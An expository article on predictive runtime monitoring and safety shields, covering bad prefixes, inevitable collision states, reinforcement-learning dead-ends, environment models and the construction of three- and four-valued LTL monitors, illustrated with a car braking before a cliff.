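# Predictive monitoring of inevitable violations: anticipatory monitors, shields and the environment models they rely on

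## Why a violation can be settled before it happens

Runtime verification checks a system while it runs, one execution at a time, whereas model checking explores every execution of a complete model in advance. Engineers use runtime verification when they have no reliable model of the whole system or can see only part of what it does. A monitor is the basic tool. It is a program that reads a run step by step and gives a verdict on a requirement, such as "the drone never hits a building".

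A running system can reach a point where it is bound to break a requirement, although nothing has gone wrong yet. A predictive monitor is meant to recognise that point, while a shield, its close relative, blocks the actions that lead there. Researchers on concurrent programs also use the term "predictive monitoring" for a different problem. For example, Farzan and Mathur (2026), in *Parametrizing Reads-From Equivalence for Predictive Monitoring*, infer from one run of a program that it could break its specification if its threads took their turns in another order.

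### Agents, traces and requirements

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains the setting with a drone that has to deliver a package among buildings without hitting anything. The drone's controller is the agent, which chooses an action at each step, such as flying one cell north on a grid. The environment is everything else that affects the outcome: the buildings, the other aircraft, and the wind, which sometimes carries the drone northeast when the controller chose north. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward after each action.

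A trace is the recorded sequence of steps in a run. Each step lists the basic facts that hold at that moment, such as that the drone is in cell 3A and the cargo door is closed. The theory usually treats traces as infinite, although every drone flight ends. Lamport's *Liveness* compares this to the set of all integers, which nobody can write down in full but which is convenient to reason about. A prefix is the part of the trace that the monitor has seen so far. A continuation is any sequence of further steps that could follow that prefix.

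A requirement states precisely which runs the designer allows, and is mathematically a set of traces. A monitor's verdict on a prefix is true if every continuation satisfies the requirement, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, writes the inconclusive verdict as a question mark. A prefix whose verdict is false is called a bad prefix. True and false verdicts are permanent because further steps only narrow the set of continuations. If all of them violated the requirement before, the ones that remain violate it too.

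Most of the literature writes requirements in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Four of them come up again and again:

- **Next**, $X\,p$: $p$ holds at the following step. $X\,\textit{braking}$ means that the car is braking one step from now.
- **Always**, $G\,p$: $p$ holds now and at every later step. $G\,(\textit{level} > 0)$ means that the tank never runs dry.
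- **Eventually**, $F\,p$: $p$ holds now or at some later step. $F\,\textit{landed}$ means that the drone lands sooner or later.
- **Until**, $p\,U\,q$: $q$ holds at some point, and $p$ holds at every step before it. $\textit{closed}\;U\;\textit{landed}$ means that the cargo door stays closed until the drone has landed, and that the drone does land.

The operators nest. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe a hot-water tank whose inlet valve wears out if it switches too often, so each setting has to last at least three seconds. With one step per second, their rule for closing the valve is

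$$G\big((\textit{open} \wedge X\,\textit{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\textit{close} \wedge XXX\,\textit{close})\big).$$

Whenever the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it stays closed for the two steps after that.

### Safety and liveness

Whether a monitor can ever catch a breach depends on the kind of requirement. A safety property has the form "something bad never happens". The valve rule is one, and so is "the tank never falls below one litre". If a run breaks a safety property, some finite part of the run proves it. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, put this into a formula. Write $P$ for the set of allowed traces, $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ steps of a trace $\sigma$, and $\beta$ for an infinite continuation. Then $P$ is a safety property if, for every trace $\sigma$,

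$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

Every forbidden trace therefore has a bad prefix. The bad thing is called "irremediable" because it happens at an identifiable point and nothing afterwards makes up for it.

A liveness property has the form "something good eventually happens", and its definition runs the other way. Every finite prefix $\alpha$, whatever it contains, has some continuation that satisfies the requirement:

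$$\forall \alpha\;\exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P.$$

"The drone eventually lands" is a liveness property. However long the drone has hovered, it might still land later, so no finite observation proves a violation. Alpern and Schneider quote Cicero on this point in a footnote: "While there's life there's hope." A monitor that has only the requirement and the run so far can therefore never report that a liveness property has failed.

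A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. Lamport discusses the complaint that liveness properties are worthless in practice because a program that eventually stops might take a billion years to do so. He points out that "it stops within a billion years" is a safety property, because the first billion years of the run are enough to refute it. Könighofer and colleagues accordingly count "the drone must reach the target within 30 minutes" as a safety property.

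Many useful requirements combine safety and liveness. The until formula above combines the safety property "the door does not open before landing" with the liveness property "the drone lands". Alpern and Schneider proved that every requirement $P$ is the intersection of a safety property $\bar P$ and a liveness property $L$. $\bar P$ is the smallest safety property that contains $P$, and it consists of all traces with no bad prefix for $P$. $L$ consists of all traces except those that are in $\bar P$ but not in $P$. All the bad prefixes of $P$ come from $\bar P$, so a theory of violations that a monitor can establish loses little by concentrating on safety.

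### The car and the cliff

By definition, any violation of a safety property shows up in a finite prefix of the execution, but the definition does not determine how much earlier the violation became inevitable. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this gap with a car heading for a cliff.

Let the car travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) straight at the edge, with no room to turn. Its brakes can take 5 m/s off its speed every second. Under full braking it needs four seconds to stop, at an average speed of 10 m/s, so it covers 40 metres. In general a vehicle with speed $v$ and deceleration $a$ needs

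$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{20^2}{2 \cdot 5} = 40 \text{ m}.$$

Now suppose the car is 35 metres from the edge and still doing 20 m/s. It will go over even if the driver brakes as hard as possible from this moment. Under full braking, the car covers $20t - 2.5t^2$ metres in $t$ seconds, so it reaches the edge at $t = 4 - \sqrt{2}$, or about 2.6 seconds, still moving at roughly 7 m/s. Until then, the requirement "always on solid ground" holds at every step. The wheels turn, the brakes work, and the distance is the only unusual sensor reading.

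Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state. The paper *Inevitable collision states* defines it as a state from which a collision eventually follows whatever trajectory the robot takes, and concludes that a robot should never find itself in one. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) restates the idea for aircraft. If $\Gamma(x,\infty)$ is the set of endless paths that the aircraft can physically fly from state $x$, and $\mathcal{X}^-$ is the set of forbidden states, then the inevitable collision states are

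$$\mathcal{X}_{ICS} = \{\,x \mid \forall \eta \in \Gamma(x,\infty)\;\exists s \geq 0:\; \eta(s) \in \mathcal{X}^-\,\}.$$

A single flyable path that stays clear for ever is enough to take $x$ out of the set.

The size of the set depends on the vehicle's speed and on what the vehicle can do. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) starts with a vehicle doing 100 km/h two metres from a wall, which clearly cannot avoid hitting it. At a standstill, the only doomed states are those inside the obstacle. As speed rises, the doomed region extends in front of the obstacle by a distance proportional to the square of the speed. The car above needs 10 metres to stop at 10 m/s, 40 at 20 m/s and 160 at 40 m/s. A vehicle that can swerve round a small obstacle has fewer doomed states than one that can only brake. LaValle also imagines a small aeroplane flying into a cave of winding corridors.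 The whole cave may count as doomed, together with every state outside it from which the plane cannot avoid going in.

A violation can become inevitable even when momentum plays no part. A drone with a top speed of 20 m/s that is five kilometres from its target after 29 of its 30 minutes can cover at most 1.2 km in the time left, so it is certain to miss the deadline.

### Detecting, announcing and preventing

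A monitor that reports when the car has gone over the edge *detects* a breach. Its report is always correct, but it comes too late to help the people inside.

A monitor that takes the brakes into account can do better by *announcing* an inevitable breach before it happens. At the 35-metre mark, it reports that the fall has become inevitable, 2.6 seconds before the car goes over under full braking. A more precise monitor would have reported this a quarter of a second earlier, just inside the 40-metre mark. Neither report can save the car, and more precision wouldn't help, because a monitor can only correctly report that the fall is inevitable once nothing can prevent it.

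A warning can still be useful when the violation is inevitable. In *Monitoring Realizability*, Ehlers and Finkbeiner describe early reporting as a guiding principle of the field because it gives a user or controller time to act before the violation does serious harm. If the car were heading for a wall instead of a cliff, full braking from 35 metres would cut the impact speed from 20 m/s to 7 m/s and the impact energy to an eighth, but the benefit is smaller for a cliff.

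*Preventing* the situation is the job of a shield, which has to act while the car can still stop. That means acting before the 40-metre mark, and in practice slightly earlier. If the shield checks the car ten times a second and the car is travelling at a steady 20 m/s, the car covers two metres between checks. The shield therefore has to brake whenever a check finds the car nearer than 42 metres, because by the next check it would be too close to stop. This is awkward because the shield overrides an agent that has not yet done anything wrong. At 41 metres the car has broken no rule and could still stop.

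Which of these jobs is worth doing depends mostly on whether the violation can be undone. A web server that misses a response deadline can meet the next one, and a plain detector gives its operators what they need to fix the problem, but a fall from a cliff cannot be undone. The difference matters more for learning agents, because they learn partly by making mistakes. As Könighofer and colleagues point out, a designer can penalise unsafe actions during training, but an agent that is still exploring may choose one anyway, and nothing guarantees that it will stop choosing them afterwards. The agent cannot learn from the penalty if its first unsafe action destroys the car.

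### The braking figure is already a model

Calling the 35-metre prefix bad is slightly misleading, because the requirement alone does not make it so. The requirement is "always on solid ground", and only the 5 m/s² limit rules out the many sequences in which the car is 35 metres from the edge at one step and parked safely at the next. A monitor built from the requirement alone has to count those sequences as possible continuations, so its verdict stays inconclusive until the car is over the edge.

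That figure is an environment model, a description of how the surroundings can respond to the agent's actions. It is only a single number for what tyres and road do when the driver presses the pedal, but the whole prediction depends on it. Lamport similarly observes that someone who only watches a program's execution cannot tell that it will never terminate, while someone who knows which algorithm produced it may be able to. The car example leaves out other drivers and gusts of wind. Once these are included and can behave in more than one way, "inevitable" can mean several different things.

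*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's input, defines an "imminent collision risk" as a situation leading to a collision that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid. For a car doing 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, that again means anything nearer than 40 metres. But in the regulation, crossing this line is the condition for an emergency manoeuvre meant to avoid the collision or at least soften it. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs only 25 metres to stop, so it can still avoid the crash if it starts braking that hard at the 40-metre line.

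On a wet road the error can go the other way. If the tyres manage only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop. A shield based on the figure of 5 m/s² brakes 42 metres from the edge, as designed, and the car goes over at 8 m/s. In their summary of the field, Könighofer and colleagues write that the guarantees of a shield are "always relative to the world model".

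## Deciding what counts as inevitable

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 45 metres from the cliff, on a road that may be dry or wet. It needs 40 metres to stop if the road is dry and 50 if it is wet. Whether the fall is already inevitable depends on how "inevitable" is defined, so anyone who builds a monitor or a shield has to define it first.

### Four meanings

Let $u$ be the prefix seen so far, $\beta$ a continuation and $P$ the set of allowed traces. The narrowest meaning uses nothing but the requirement:

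$$\forall \beta:\; u\beta \notin P.$$

This is the bad prefix again. For the car, it gives no warning before the edge.

A designer who has an environment model can ignore the continuations that it rules out. If $M$ is the set of traces that the model allows, the breach is inevitable within the model when

$$\forall \beta:\; u\beta \in M \Rightarrow u\beta \notin P.$$

With both road surfaces in the model, this becomes true 40 metres from the edge, because any closer than that, the car will reach the edge even on a dry road. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) states the same condition as a rule for when a monitor may leave its verdict open. The observations must still fit both a run that satisfies the requirement and one that violates it, and the assumptions must allow both runs.

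Neither formula distinguishes what the agent decides from what happens to it. To separate them, let $\sigma$ be a strategy, a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. Let $e$ be a way for the environment to respond that the model allows, and let $\rho(\sigma,e)$ be the continuation that results. The environment can force a breach if

$$\forall \sigma\;\exists e:\; u\,\rho(\sigma,e) \notin P.$$

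A state is dangerous if this holds. The car's state becomes dangerous 50 metres from the edge, because from there the car can't stop in time on a wet road. If the road happens to be dry, a driver who brakes hard at 45 metres still stops five metres short of the edge.

The last meaning puts a number on that luck. The designer picks a limit $\lambda$ and counts the breach as inevitable when even the safest strategy leaves a greater risk:

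$$\min_{\sigma}\, \Pr(\text{breach} \mid u, \sigma) > \lambda.$$

If the road is wet one day in ten, the smallest achievable risk at 45 metres is 10%. The alarm therefore goes off at 50 metres if the limit is 5%, and at 40 metres if the limit is 20%. A violation with a 10% risk is not literally inevitable, but a designer who has to choose when to intervene may well care about it.

### The ignition controller

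A monitor that waits for a bad prefix is optimistic because it gives no warning as long as one good future exists. Warning whenever some bad future exists would be useless because, as Ehlers and Finkbeiner point out, a bad future exists from the first step, so the alarm would never stop. They look for the right moment to warn between these two extremes, using a car's ignition controller as their example.

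The controller receives one signal, *ignite*, and sends two, *charge* and *spark*. It has to charge the coil before each spark. To save energy, it may start charging only in the step right after an ignition request. And every request must eventually lead to a spark:

$$G(\textit{ignite} \rightarrow F\,\textit{spark}).$$

In the example run, the controller responds to the first request by charging the coil and then firing the spark. After the second request, it fails to charge the coil. This breaks no rule yet, because the requirement sets no deadline for the spark, so an ordinary monitor's verdict stays inconclusive. But the controller must still fire a spark, the coil is empty, and it isn't allowed to charge the coil until another request arrives. If none ever does, it can't fire the spark without breaking another rule.

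To capture this, Ehlers and Finkbeiner use four verdicts:

- *Violation*: no continuation satisfies the requirement.
- *Unrealizable*: some continuation satisfies it, but the environment can force a breach.
- *Realizable*: the controller can guarantee the requirement from here, though it could still break it.
- *Fulfilled*: every continuation satisfies it.

The monitor's verdict starts as realizable and drops to unrealizable when the controller fails to charge the coil. The driver then happens to make a third request. The controller charges the coil this time, one spark answers both outstanding requests, and the verdict returns to realizable. Later the controller fires a spark without charging first. No continuation can repair that, so the verdict permanently becomes violation.

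An ordinary true or false verdict never changes, whereas "unrealizable" can be withdrawn. The fault it reported is still real, even though the driver happened to rescue the run, because a correct controller could have guaranteed the requirement whatever the driver did before the mistake, and no controller could afterwards. The monitor has also caught an error in a liveness requirement, which a monitor with only the requirement and the run could never report. It can do this because it also uses information about which signals the controller sets and which come from outside. It computes the verdicts by treating the run as a game between the controller and its environment, and the same kind of game produces shields.

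A verdict of "unrealizable" doesn't show how urgent the problem is, so Ehlers and Finkbeiner also test whether the environment can force a bad prefix within finitely many steps. This splits each of the two middle verdicts in two, making six levels. In their example, a pilot's flight control system can no longer guarantee its specification. An emergency landing may be justified if the environment can force a violation in finite time, but if forcing one would take forever, the pilot may do better to fly on and report the malfunction after a normal landing.

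The ignition controller is in the slower category because its requirement is breached only if no request ever comes again, and one always still might. The car at 45 metres is in the urgent category because the outcome is decided within seconds on a wet road. The test matters only for requirements with a liveness part, since every breach of a pure safety property shows up in a finite prefix.

The ignition example also shows that forcing and probability can give very different verdicts. Suppose that at every step a new request arrives with a probability of at least 1%. The chance of waiting 1,000 steps without one is at most $0.99^{1000}$, about 0.004%, and the chance of waiting forever is zero. The smallest achievable risk of a breach is therefore zero, and a monitor would never raise an alarm, whatever its risk limit. The "unrealizable" verdict is useful to an engineer looking for bugs in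 the controller, but someone who only wants the engine to start may not need it.

### Collisions and dead ends

Roboticists and machine learning researchers reached similar definitions while working on their own problems. For the robots in Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable collision states*, which of the four meanings fits depends on the obstacles. If the robot knows exactly how the obstacles will move, the environment has only one possible behaviour, so "inevitable within the model" and "the environment can force it" mean the same thing.

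In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues consider a robot finding its way through a pedestrian zone. The robot cannot determine whether it is in an inevitable collision state, because that depends on what the pedestrians do next. If it assumed the worst, so many states would count as possible collision states that it would keep stopping to wait.

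The risk of a state can be defined as a probability. Each manoeuvre open to the robot has an estimated chance of avoiding a collision, and the risk is one minus the highest of these chances. The risk equals 1 exactly when the state is an inevitable collision state in the original sense, so the original definition is the extreme case of the new one.

The estimated risk depends on how the people behave. Althoff and colleagues distinguish "passive" obstacles, which ignore the robot, from "active" ones, which try to get out of its way. As long as nobody is hostile, assuming that obstacles are passive never gives a lower risk than assuming that they are active. A designer who doesn't know how helpful the pedestrians will be can therefore make the cautious assumption that they are passive.

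A robot has infinitely many possible manoeuvres, so in practice a program checks only a limited selection, mostly ways of braking. If it finds an escape, the state is certainly not an inevitable collision state, at least within the model. If it finds none, there may still be an escape among the manoeuvres it didn't check. When the program only has to decide whether a state is an inevitable collision state, checking fewer manoeuvres therefore causes extra false alarms but no missed dangers. Other shortcuts have worse drawbacks. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most approximation methods are either overly conservative or fail to give proper safety guarantees.

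The corresponding term in reinforcement learning is "dead-end". *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) addresses the problem of agents entering dead-ends while exploring. It defines a dead-end as a state from which every trajectory reaches an undesired final state with probability 1 after some finite number of steps. Fatemi and colleagues note that the agent gets a signal when it reaches the final state but none when it enters the dead-end, which may begin long before. Between those two points, the agent keeps choosing actions that cannot prevent the undesired final state.

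Under this strict definition, a state is not a dead-end if there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance of escape. Dead-ends therefore include only states where a violation is inevitable within the model, not all dangerous states. Some researchers narrow the definition further to make learning possible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) assumes that a violation follows an "irrecoverable" state within a fixed number of steps. This excludes states from which a violation is certain but may take arbitrarily long.

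### The best policy or the actual one

All these definitions assume that the agent will do everything right from now on. They therefore count a driver asleep at the wheel 200 metres from a cliff as safe, because the car could still be stopped in time.

A monitor can instead use the policy $\pi$ that the agent actually follows, and check whether $\Pr(\text{breach} \mid u, \pi)$ exceeds the limit. This risk is never lower than the risk under the best policy.

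Judging safety by an agent's current policy can seriously handicap an agent that is still learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a beginner who drives off a narrow road several times, concludes that narrow roads are very dangerous, and stops practising on them. The cause is the beginner's poor driving, but a safety estimate based on the beginner's own policy would still rate the road as dangerous. An earlier method called Recovery RL has this flaw. It judges each action by what the agent's current policy would do next, so it blocks many safe actions early in training, when that policy is poor.

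Zhang and colleagues put an expert in the passenger seat. They train a separate recovery policy whose only goal is safety, and they judge each action by whether the recovery policy could still rescue the situation. Write $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ for the expected future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, where the only cost is a safety violation. If $Q^*$ is the same quantity for the best possible recovery policy, then

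$$Q^*(s,a) \le Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

for every state and action. An action that passes the threshold under the agent's own policy therefore also passes under the best one. Judging by the best policy never blocks more, and it usually blocks less.

The argument holds only if the expert can actually take control. If a shield can only brake in a straight line, its predictions shouldn't assume a skilful swerve, even if one is possible in principle. They have to be based on the policy that will be in control once the shield intervenes. A human supervisor who receives a warning, however, wants to know what will happen if nobody intervenes, so for the sleeping driver the prediction has to be based on the actual policy.

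### When the sensors miss something

A prediction also depends on what the monitor can see. *Predictability of event occurrences in partially-observed discrete-event systems* (Genc and Lafortune, 2009) examines whether a monitor could announce every fault before it happens without raising false alarms. It models the machine as a finite set of states linked by events, only some of which the sensors register.

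Miao, Jančar and colleagues, in *Weak Prognosability of Discrete Event Systems*, restate the definition with all its quantifiers. Let $s$ be any run that ends in a fault, and let $t$ and $t'$ be runs without one. Write $o(t)$ for what the sensors register during $t$, and $v$ for a continuation of $t'$ that the model allows. The faults are predictable if

$$\exists K\;\forall s\;\exists t\;\forall t'\;\forall v:\; \big(o(t') = o(t) \,\wedge\, |v| \ge K\big) \Rightarrow v \text{ contains a fault},$$

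where $t$ is a prefix of $s$. So every faulty run must contain a moment, before the fault, at which the monitor can be sure. To be sure, it has to consider every run $t'$ that would have produced the same readings, and each of them must lead to a fault within $K$ steps.

*Predictability of Event Occurrences in Timed Systems* (Cassez and Grastien, 2013) gives the example of a machine that can behave in two ways. In the harmless case, a hidden event $d$ comes first, followed by $a$ and then a series of $b$s. In the other case, $a$ comes first, then $c$, then the fault. A monitor that has observed only $a$ can't distinguish the two cases, because the sensors don't detect $d$. Once it observes $c$, the fault is certain. Every fault in this machine is therefore predictable, but only one event in advance.

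A monitor with a clock can predict the fault earlier. In the timed version of the example, a harmless run always produces a $b$ within the first two time units. If no $b$ has appeared by then, the fault is inevitable, and it is still at least three time units away. The monitor can therefore report the fault without waiting for $c$.

Under Genc and Lafortune's condition, a whole system counts as unpredictable if even one fault can occur without warning from the sensors. Miao and colleagues consider this too strict for large systems with few sensors, and propose a weaker condition under which the monitor must be able to predict at least one faulty run. This demands very little, since a system can satisfy it when one rare fault is predictable and all the common ones are not. The weaker condition is also harder to check. Miao and colleagues prove that checking it is PSPACE-complete, which makes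 an efficient general algorithm unlikely, whereas the original condition can be checked in polynomial time.

### Warning or blocking

The four meanings compare as follows for the car, assuming the road is wet one day in ten. An alarm counts as false here if the driver can still stop in time by braking as hard as possible.

| Meaning of "inevitable" | Distance at which the alarm comes | Time to the edge at 20 m/s | False alarms |
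|---|---|---|---|
| No continuation satisfies the requirement | 0 m | none | none |
| No continuation in the model satisfies it | 40 m | 2 s | none |
| Smallest achievable risk above 20% | 40 m | 2 s | none |
| Smallest achievable risk above 5% | 50 m | 2.5 s | up to 9 in 10 |
| The environment can force a breach | 50 m | 2.5 s | up to 9 in 10 |

A monitor should warn that a breach is certain only when no continuation in the model satisfies the property. People respond to such a warning by bracing for impact or abandoning the vehicle, and they will soon ignore a monitor that tells them to do so on nine dry days out of ten, when the car could still have stopped. A shield against an irreversible breach has to act earlier, while blocking an action can still prevent the breach, so it must keep the agent out of every state from which the environment can force one. The shield's false alarms also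 do less harm, because on a dry day the car only brakes ten metres earlier than it had to.

Bollig notes that a model may include runs that are impossible in reality. Such errors make the monitor warn later and the shield step in earlier. Suppose a cautious designer, unsure of the road, allows any braking figure from 3 to 6 m/s², a wider range than is possible in reality. The warning now comes at 33 metres instead of 40, because the monitor has to allow for braking at 6 m/s². The shield steps in at 67 metres instead of 50, because it has to allow for braking at only 3 m/s². The warning leaves less time to react and the shield allows less freedom, but both remain sound.

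Poor sensors have a similar effect. A monitor can announce a breach with certainty only once a breach is inevitable in every run that fits its readings, while a shield that guarantees safety must act as soon as one of those runs is in danger.

A warning sometimes has to come before the bad outcome is certain. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues applied dead-ends to intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They trained neural networks on the records of 19,611 patients to estimate the smallest achievable probability of death after each treatment. They raise a "red flag" when the median of these estimates across the 25 treatments exceeds 25% and a companion estimate of the chance of recovery falls below 75%. This criterion is much weaker than the strict definition of a dead-end,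 and they warn doctors not to interpret a red flag as one.

Up to 48 hours before death, the red flag picked out 2.7% of the patients who died, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Because far more patients survived than died, these rates would amount to about eight correct flags and five false ones if they held for the whole test group of 282 deaths and 2,660 survivors. Flags that stayed up for more than eight hours were much more reliable, occurring in 32.6% of the patients who died and 0.5% of the survivors, or roughly 92 against 13. But doctors who wait for that confirmation lose eight hours in which a change of treatment might have helped. Fatemi and colleagues intend the flags to draw a doctor's attention, and say that nobody should use them alone to withhold treatment. When a false alarm leads only to a second look at the patient, the early flag is the better choice.

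Shields need a risk limit when guarding against the worst case would block every action, as with the robot in the pedestrian zone. How low the limit can go depends on the cost of intervening. *RESCUE* (2026) measured this cost for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The main tests, where the robots were already good at their tasks, did not show that any monitor cost less than never intervening. Replacing an immediate stop and reset with a scripted recovery movement cut the excess cost by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4, without changing the monitors.

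## Building a monitor from the requirement alone

The simplest predictive monitor uses only the requirement and the run so far. It can still report some violations early, because two parts of a requirement can become impossible to satisfy together several steps before the run violates either of them.

### Two rules for verdicts

*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) sets out rules that any logic for monitoring should obey, two of which concern timing. *Impartiality* forbids a monitor to answer true or false while some continuation of the execution could still prove the answer wrong. *Anticipation* requires it to answer as soon as every possible continuation would lead to the same answer.

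Each rule is trivial to satisfy on its own. A monitor that always returns "inconclusive" is impartial, and one that returns an arbitrary true or false at the first step is never late. Together, the two rules determine the verdict on every prefix, giving the familiar three values of true, false and inconclusive.

A logic with only two truth values cannot obey both. Under the usual finite-trace reading, $F\,\textit{landed}$ is false until the drone lands and true afterwards, so an operator who treated false as a violation would abort every flight.

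Anticipation is the harder rule to implement. Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, in *General Anticipatory Monitoring for Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, illustrate it with the formula $XX\,\textit{false}$, which no run can satisfy because it requires a contradiction two steps ahead. A naive monitor reports the violation only after two steps, while an anticipatory monitor outputs false at time 0. They also note that, with anticipation, two formulas with the same meaning get the same verdicts at the same steps.

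An impartial monitor never changes a definite verdict. Once a web server misses one deadline, a monitor for "every request gets an answer within a second" reports false forever, so it cannot flag later misses. Kallwies and colleagues therefore distinguish this kind of monitoring from *recurrent* monitoring, which checks at every step whether the requirement holds from that step onwards. The distinction hardly matters for a car at a cliff, where the first violation is catastrophic.

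### Bad prefixes and informative prefixes

Some monitoring tools wait for more than a bad prefix. They look for what Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, call an *informative* prefix, one that tells the whole story of the violation. Their example is

$$G\big(p \vee (Xq \wedge X\neg q)\big).$$

The formula requires that at every step, either $p$ holds or the next step both has and lacks $q$. Since the second option is impossible, the formula is equivalent to $G\,p$, and a run violates it irreversibly at the first step without $p$. A monitor that checks the formula piece by piece doesn't detect this immediately, because it records that the next step must both have and lack $q$, then waits for that step. The prefix is therefore informative only once it includes the step after $p$ fails.

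The formal definition labels each step of a prefix with the parts of the negated formula that have to hold there. The prefix is informative if the labels of the first step include the whole negation and no obligation remains after the last step. For $XX\,\textit{false}$, the negation is $XX\,\textit{true}$, and its last obligation must be met at the third step. The shortest informative prefix therefore has three steps, although the empty prefix is already bad.

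Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, show how much depends on the wording. These three formulas all mean "$p$ always holds":

- $G\,p$, for which every bad prefix is informative. Kupferman and Vardi call such formulas intentionally safe.
- $G(p \vee X\,\textit{false})$, for which the informative prefix comes one step late. This is an accidentally safe formula.
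- $G(p \vee F\,\textit{false})$, which is pathologically safe. Its negation contains the obligation $G\,\textit{true}$, which never runs out, so no prefix is ever informative.

A monitor that looks only for informative prefixes would never report a breach of the third formula.

Kupferman and Vardi were checking complete models in advance, so they needed to recognise only one bad prefix of each violating run, and a delay of a few steps did no harm. For natural formulas, an automaton that does this is no harder to build than the one model checkers already use, whereas an automaton that recognises every bad prefix can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. On a running system, however, the purpose of the monitor is to provide those few steps of warning. Bauer and colleagues therefore consider monitors that wait for informative prefixes inferior, though they concede that a user may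 find it harder to understand why an uninformative prefix is bad.

Kupferman and Vardi expect accidentally and pathologically safe formulas to be rare, because they contain redundancy that a careful author would remove. This is plausible for a single formula, but less so for a rulebook that several people have written, where each rule can be sensible on its own and the contradiction appears only when the rules are combined.

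### From formula to monitor

The three-valued construction of Bauer and colleagues detects every bad prefix as soon as it occurs. It uses Büchi automata, which have a finite number of states connected by arrows and read infinite traces. Each arrow has a condition on the current step. A step can satisfy the conditions on several arrows from the same state, so one trace can follow many paths. The automaton accepts a trace if at least one path passes through an accepting state infinitely often.

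1. Translate the requirement $\varphi$ into a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. Do the same for the negation $\neg\varphi$. Negating the formula first is much easier than turning the finished automaton into its opposite.
2. In each automaton, find the states from which no infinite trace can be accepted, and strike them out. A state survives if some path from it reaches a loop that contains an accepting state. A standard graph search settles this for all states in time proportional to the size of the automaton.
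3. Read what is left as an ordinary automaton on finite prefixes in which every surviving state accepts. If a prefix can reach a surviving state in the automaton for $\varphi$, then at least one continuation satisfies $\varphi$.
4. Make both automata deterministic. The new states are sets of old ones: after each step, the monitor keeps the set of all states that some path could have reached.
5. Run the two side by side, attach a verdict to each pair of sets, and merge pairs that behave identically.

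Write $R(u)$ for the set of surviving states that the automaton for $\varphi$ can be in after the prefix $u$, and $N(u)$ for the same set in the automaton for $\neg\varphi$. The verdict is

$$[u \models \varphi] = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if } N(u) = \emptyset,\\ \text{false} & \text{if } R(u) = \emptyset,\\ ? & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The two sets cannot both be empty, since every continuation satisfies either $\varphi$ or its negation.

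Step 2 lets the monitor anticipate violations. In an automaton for $XX\,\textit{false}$, a path can run for a step or two before it gets stuck, and a monitor that only followed the transitions would not report the violation until then. Step 2 removes every state of this automaton because none leads to an accepted trace. $R$ is therefore empty before the monitor has read anything, and the verdict is false immediately.

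Bauer and colleagues work through an example from C++. The language does not define the order in which a program creates objects before its main function starts, so a thread that starts too early may try to use a lock that does not exist yet. The requirement is that no thread starts until initialisation has finished, written $\neg\textit{spawn}\;U\;\textit{init}$.

| What the monitor has read | $R$ | $N$ | Verdict |
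|---|---|---|---|
| neither event so far | not empty | not empty | inconclusive |
| *spawn* before any *init* | empty | not empty | false |
| *init* before any *spawn* | not empty | empty | true |

Pairing the automata gives four states, and merging equivalent states leaves the three listed in the table. This construction always produces the smallest deterministic monitor for the requirement.

Some monitors also have a state in which the verdict is inconclusive and will stay so. For $GF\,p$, "$p$ holds infinitely often", every prefix can be extended to satisfy the formula or to violate it, so the monitor never reaches a definite verdict. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix *ugly* if no definite verdict can follow it. If the monitor starts in such a state, an engineer can see before deployment that it is useless for the requirement.

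### Four verdicts for runs that end

For some requirements, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", the three-valued monitor always returns "inconclusive". Engineers often write such requirements, so in 2008 Bauer and colleagues split the inconclusive verdict into "presumably true" and "presumably false", depending on whether the run would satisfy the requirement if it stopped now.

The split is most natural for runs that end, such as flights, auctions or insurance claims. Linear temporal logic has a version for finite traces in which $F\,p$ means that $p$ holds at some point before the run ends. The monitor then checks whether the prefix satisfies the requirement as it stands, and whether any continuation would reverse that result.

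| If the run ended now | Some continuation reverses it | No continuation reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| the requirement would hold | currently satisfied | permanently satisfied |
| the requirement would fail | currently violated | permanently violated |

The example above is currently violated while a request is waiting and currently satisfied again once the request is answered. "Permanent violation" is another name for a bad prefix. These verdicts have little in common with the four that Ehlers and Finkbeiner used for the ignition controller, which depend on what the environment can force.

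The construction is simpler than the one for infinite traces because a single deterministic automaton on finite words is enough. Its accepting states are those in which the requirement would hold if the run ended there. An accepting state gets the verdict "permanently satisfied" if it leads only to accepting states, and "currently satisfied" otherwise. A non-accepting state gets "permanently violated" if it leads to no accepting state, and "currently violated" otherwise.

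### Rewriting the formula as the run goes on

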